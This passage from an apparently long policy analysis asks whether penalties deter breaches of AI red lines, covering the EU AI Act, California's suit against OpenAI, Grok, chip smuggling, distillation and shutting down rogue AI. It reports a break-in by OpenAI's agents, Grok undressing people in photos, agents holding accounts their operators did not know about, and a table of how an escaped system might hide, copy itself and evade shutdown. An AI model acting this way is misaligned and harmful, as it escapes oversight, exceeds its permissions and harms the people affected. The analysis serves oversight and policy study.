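| US controls on chip exports | Criminal investigations | Prosecutions and settlements | Smugglers and buyers found other routes |
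| US companies' bans on copying their models | The companies traced the accounts | Closed accounts | New accounts within hours |
| California's claim that OpenAI lacked safeguards | A break-in by OpenAI's agents | A lawsuit | Too early to tell |

### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU's first AI bans took effect on February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from August 2, 2026, 18 months later, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement a year earlier. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025, while the chapter that gives market regulators their powers followed in August 2026.

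Many governments were also slow to name their enforcers. They had until August 2, 2025, to designate authorities and a national contact point, but in March 2026 the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). When the Commission asked governments whether the list of bans needed changing, most saw no need and noted that they had no practical cases from which to judge whether the bans worked.

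The Commission moved faster on the newest ban, which covers intimate images made without consent. On December 2, 2026, the day the ban took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services, The Brussels Times reported. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, and the Commission is taking comments on its guidelines until January 8, 2027. But the operators of these sites had months of notice and evidently were not deterred when the ban took effect.

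The Commission's AI Office also supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. These companies must manage serious risks but face few outright prohibitions. The office sent them its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about the security and monitoring of advanced models and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since.

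*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up these requests with every further step the law allows, from testing the models to fines and removal from the market. The letter also asks for the capacity to check companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what the companies declare. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes an earlier appeal from groups that thought the first three to six months would set companies' expectations for years. This is plausible because the companies have so little experience of the enforcer.

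The EU also has reasons to hold back. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A company that expects such pressure to work will take any threat of a fine less seriously.

### What the EU's ceiling could deter

The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. William Fry notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. This difference greatly affects deterrence when the response comes late, because the chance of a penalty must then be at least the gain divided by the penalty.

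Suppose two companies each break a ban for a year before a regulator fines them. The large one earns an extra €500 million from the violation. The small one does little besides the banned activity, and half its turnover is profit.

| | Large company | Small app maker |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €50 billion | €2 million |
| Assumed gain from the violation | €500 million | €1 million |
| Maximum fine | €3.5 billion | €140,000 |
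| Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter | 14% | impossible |

The maximum fine is high enough to deter the large company if it expects a fine close to that amount. If it expects a fine of €350 million, a tenth of the maximum, even the certainty of being fined would not be enough. The small company would profit from the violation even if it were sure to pay the maximum fine, unless an authority also took its app off the market within about seven weeks. Apple and Google can probably do more about apps like this one by removing them than a regulator can by fining their makers.

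Regulators must also be able to collect the fines they impose. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under EU privacy law for building a database of faces scraped from the internet, a practice the AI Act now bans. Clearview had no office in Europe, and the authority said that earlier fines from other European regulators did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

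### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but none has been widely reported. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

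Both laws penalize developers for concealing information or breaking their own published rules, and neither sets a limit on AI capabilities. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in that group. That could be enough to make a company file a report that would only embarrass it, but it would not be enough if the report might expose the company to a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

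The most serious case so far is the July break-in at Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI over it on November 16, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

This argument avoids much of the difficulty of attributing an attack when AI agents act without orders. California only has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in, not that anyone there wanted it. If courts accept this, developers will have a reason to restrain their agents regardless of the agents' instructions. But the suit came four months after the attack and could take years, which is a long time given the pace of AI development.

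### Grok's sexualized images

In December 2025, people found that Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, would undress the people in photographs on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users generated and spread on X. Detection and attribution, which are difficult for most AI red lines, required almost no work here because anyone could see the images and everyone knew which company's system had made them.

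Major governments responded within days, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, but in very different ways.

| Government | Response |
|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Banned Grok |
| Britain | Opened an investigation by Ofcom, the media regulator |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices |
| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve documents, then opened a formal investigation |
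| India | Demanded compliance reports |
| Brazil | The chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action |
| California | The attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter |

Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), then blocked such images in jurisdictions where they were illegal. The threats therefore seem to have had some effect, but mainly in places whose governments had made them. Users in countries with weaker laws could still make the images.

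The restrictions also did not fully work. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* (October 2026) notes that Reuters had found Grok still generating sexualized images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

The formal investigations have been slow. Britain can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In an October update, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom (2026) said it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. If it provisionally finds a violation, X can reply before a final decision.

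The Commission opened its case in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and the case was still open in December. The Commission has fined only two companies under that law, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025, before the Grok investigation began.

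Some of the changes came without a penalty. Ofcom said at the outset that British law did not let it investigate images made in the Grok app, which is separate from X. SpaceXAI still blocked users of the app from making images of real people in revealing clothing, and later blocked people in Britain from making or viewing pornography with it. While collecting evidence, Ofcom also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, and X fixed this. An investigation can evidently change a company's behavior even where the regulator could not have fined it, although the company was also under pressure from users, lawmakers and other governments.

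The EU's self-assessment system gave no warning. Large platforms must report each year on the risks their services create, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Self-reporting is the kind of evidence that Danish tax auditors found least reliable, and X also chose which services to report on.

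### Chip export controls

The most developed system of penalties covers a physical good, AI chips. The United States bans exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and requires licenses for some others. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to a scheme that used falsified paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers containing such chips to China. Prosecutors accuse the group of setting out thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. Inspectors counting chips under an AI agreement would therefore have to check that the chips work.

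The penalties can be large. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. But penalties fall mostly on sellers and middlemen, and the labs that end up with the chips are usually out of reach. If a smuggler goes to prison, the buyer loses a shipment but can look for another supplier.

Nobody knows what share of the smuggling the authorities catch. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Assuming a price of $30,000 a chip, the Hsu case involved about 5,300 chips, which would be under 4% of a year's flow by the middle estimate and more than half by the lowest. These percentages are not detection rates, because the scheme also ran into 2025. But the wide range shows how little the authorities can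 infer about their chances of detecting smuggling from the cases they win.

A senior US official said in February 2026 that Washington believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's fastest. Chinese labs can also get around the controls without smuggling. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* lists renting American chips through data centers in other countries and physically carrying training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. When Washington restricts a Chinese technology company by name, the company may set up a new, unrestricted subsidiary within weeks.

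American policy has moved in both directions over the year. In January 2026 the government stopped refusing licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips by default and began judging applications case by case. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, and The Straits Times reports that the new measures cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Altman would call the earlier controls an incomplete line because they left this route open. But a company that expects the rules to loosen again has less reason to give up its workarounds.

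### Copying American models through their outputs

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The technique is common and often legitimate, but American developers forbid competitors to use it on their models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their own models.

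In this case, the victims noticed the violation and named the culprits but had no effective penalty. Anthropic closed the accounts, and other accounts replaced them within hours. Based on the reported figures, each account supplied only about 670 exchanges on average, so losing one did the labs very little harm. Just Security describes the expected cost to the violators as near zero.

The same article proposes that the US government respond in three phases:

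1. Add the three labs to the Entity List, which would require a license for exporting American technology to them, and refuse most licenses.
2. Stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for AI training, and impose sanctions on the executives, engineers and account brokers involved.
3. Freeze the labs' assets and cut them off from the American economy, with the threat of the same for foreign companies that help them.

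At each phase, Washington would say what the labs had to do to have the measures lifted, such as verifiably ending the copying. According to the article, going straight to the third phase would provoke retaliation and waste the leverage. The phased approach applies marginal deterrence to sanctions, because a lab in the first phase would still have a lot to lose.

The labs would learn little about Washington's resolve from the first phase, however, because the article predicts little disruption to American and allied companies. Later phases would hurt those companies more, especially if China restricted exports of the minerals that American industry needs, as it has done before. For a firm threat to work, Washington would have to persuade the labs that it would accept this harm.

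The line is also open to dispute. It comes from companies' terms of service, and it is legally uncertain whether outputs copied this way count as trade secrets. American labs also trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, an objection the article discusses. A government that enforced this line would have to explain why copying a model's outputs deserves sanctions when scraping does not.

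### The White House accord

Some recent red lines have no penalty. In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, the companies say they believe each of them "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it involved a lot of self-policing.

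Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the accord by the standard for agreements with CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The article, by a former negotiator of these agreements, points out that nothing in the accord legally compels the companies to change their behavior, and that it does not change their commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead. The only firm promise, marked by the word "will", is to meet regularly and establish standards. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

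Customers, staff or politicians might punish a company for breaking a public promise, but only if they can tell that it has. A company that skips one of the four layers has not broken a promise, because it only said that it should have them. The standards that the companies agreed to write might eventually include commitments definite enough to break.

### Whether US authorities could shut a system down

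When an AI system is causing harm, the most useful response may be to stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, examines whether US authorities could cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

Cutting the power would be the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and does the most damage to others.

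| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or operator | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, and a court order takes time |
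| Block its network connections | Internet and data center companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves abroad |

Parts of the problem already exist. Colgan and colleagues write that AI agents have acquired and used accounts their operators did not know about, and that in two recent events data centers kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. They consider a shutdown most plausible when a moderately dangerous system runs on machines that the authorities can find. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, though in a national emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

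Finding the machines could also be difficult. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those a cap on training would cover. According to the report, current proposals deal mainly with who should decide to stop a system and leave open how to carry out that decision.

This gap weakens deterrence less than it might seem. If a company deliberately crosses a red line, a court can order its owners to stop, and they can be fined or jailed if they refuse. The missing power would matter most for a system that nobody controls, which no threat of punishment can deter. Such a threat could still deter the system's developer beforehand, but the main threat to the developer is liability for the harm, as in California's suit, and a slow shutdown would only increase that harm.

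### Cases are a poor measure of violations

The number of penalties does not show whether a red line works. Five fines could come from 100 violations of which the regulator caught 5%, or from ten of which it caught half. No fines could mean that everyone complied or that nobody looked for violations. Penalty records also leave out the violations that were deterred.

The known violations are a biased sample, weighted toward those that are easy to detect. Grok's images were public, smuggled chips are physical objects that pass through customs, and the copying of Claude left records on Anthropic's own servers. The sample includes no case of a lab secretly automating its research or an army letting a machine launch an operation. Either government could already have broken the Trump-Xi understanding without the other knowing. The sample probably also leans toward careless actors, since careful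 ones would comply or hide their violations better.

It is also hard to tell what caused a company to change its conduct. X came under pressure from many sources in the same few weeks, so nobody can say which of them made it restrict Grok.

Checks that do not depend on suspicion would give better evidence. The Danish researchers could estimate tax evasion because they audited people at random. The closest equivalent in the AI record is the count of nudification websites, which started from the ten most popular sites rather than from those a regulator had already pursued. Repeating the count every few months, and testing whether the sites still produce the banned images for users in the EU, would show well before the first fine whether the ban is having an effect.
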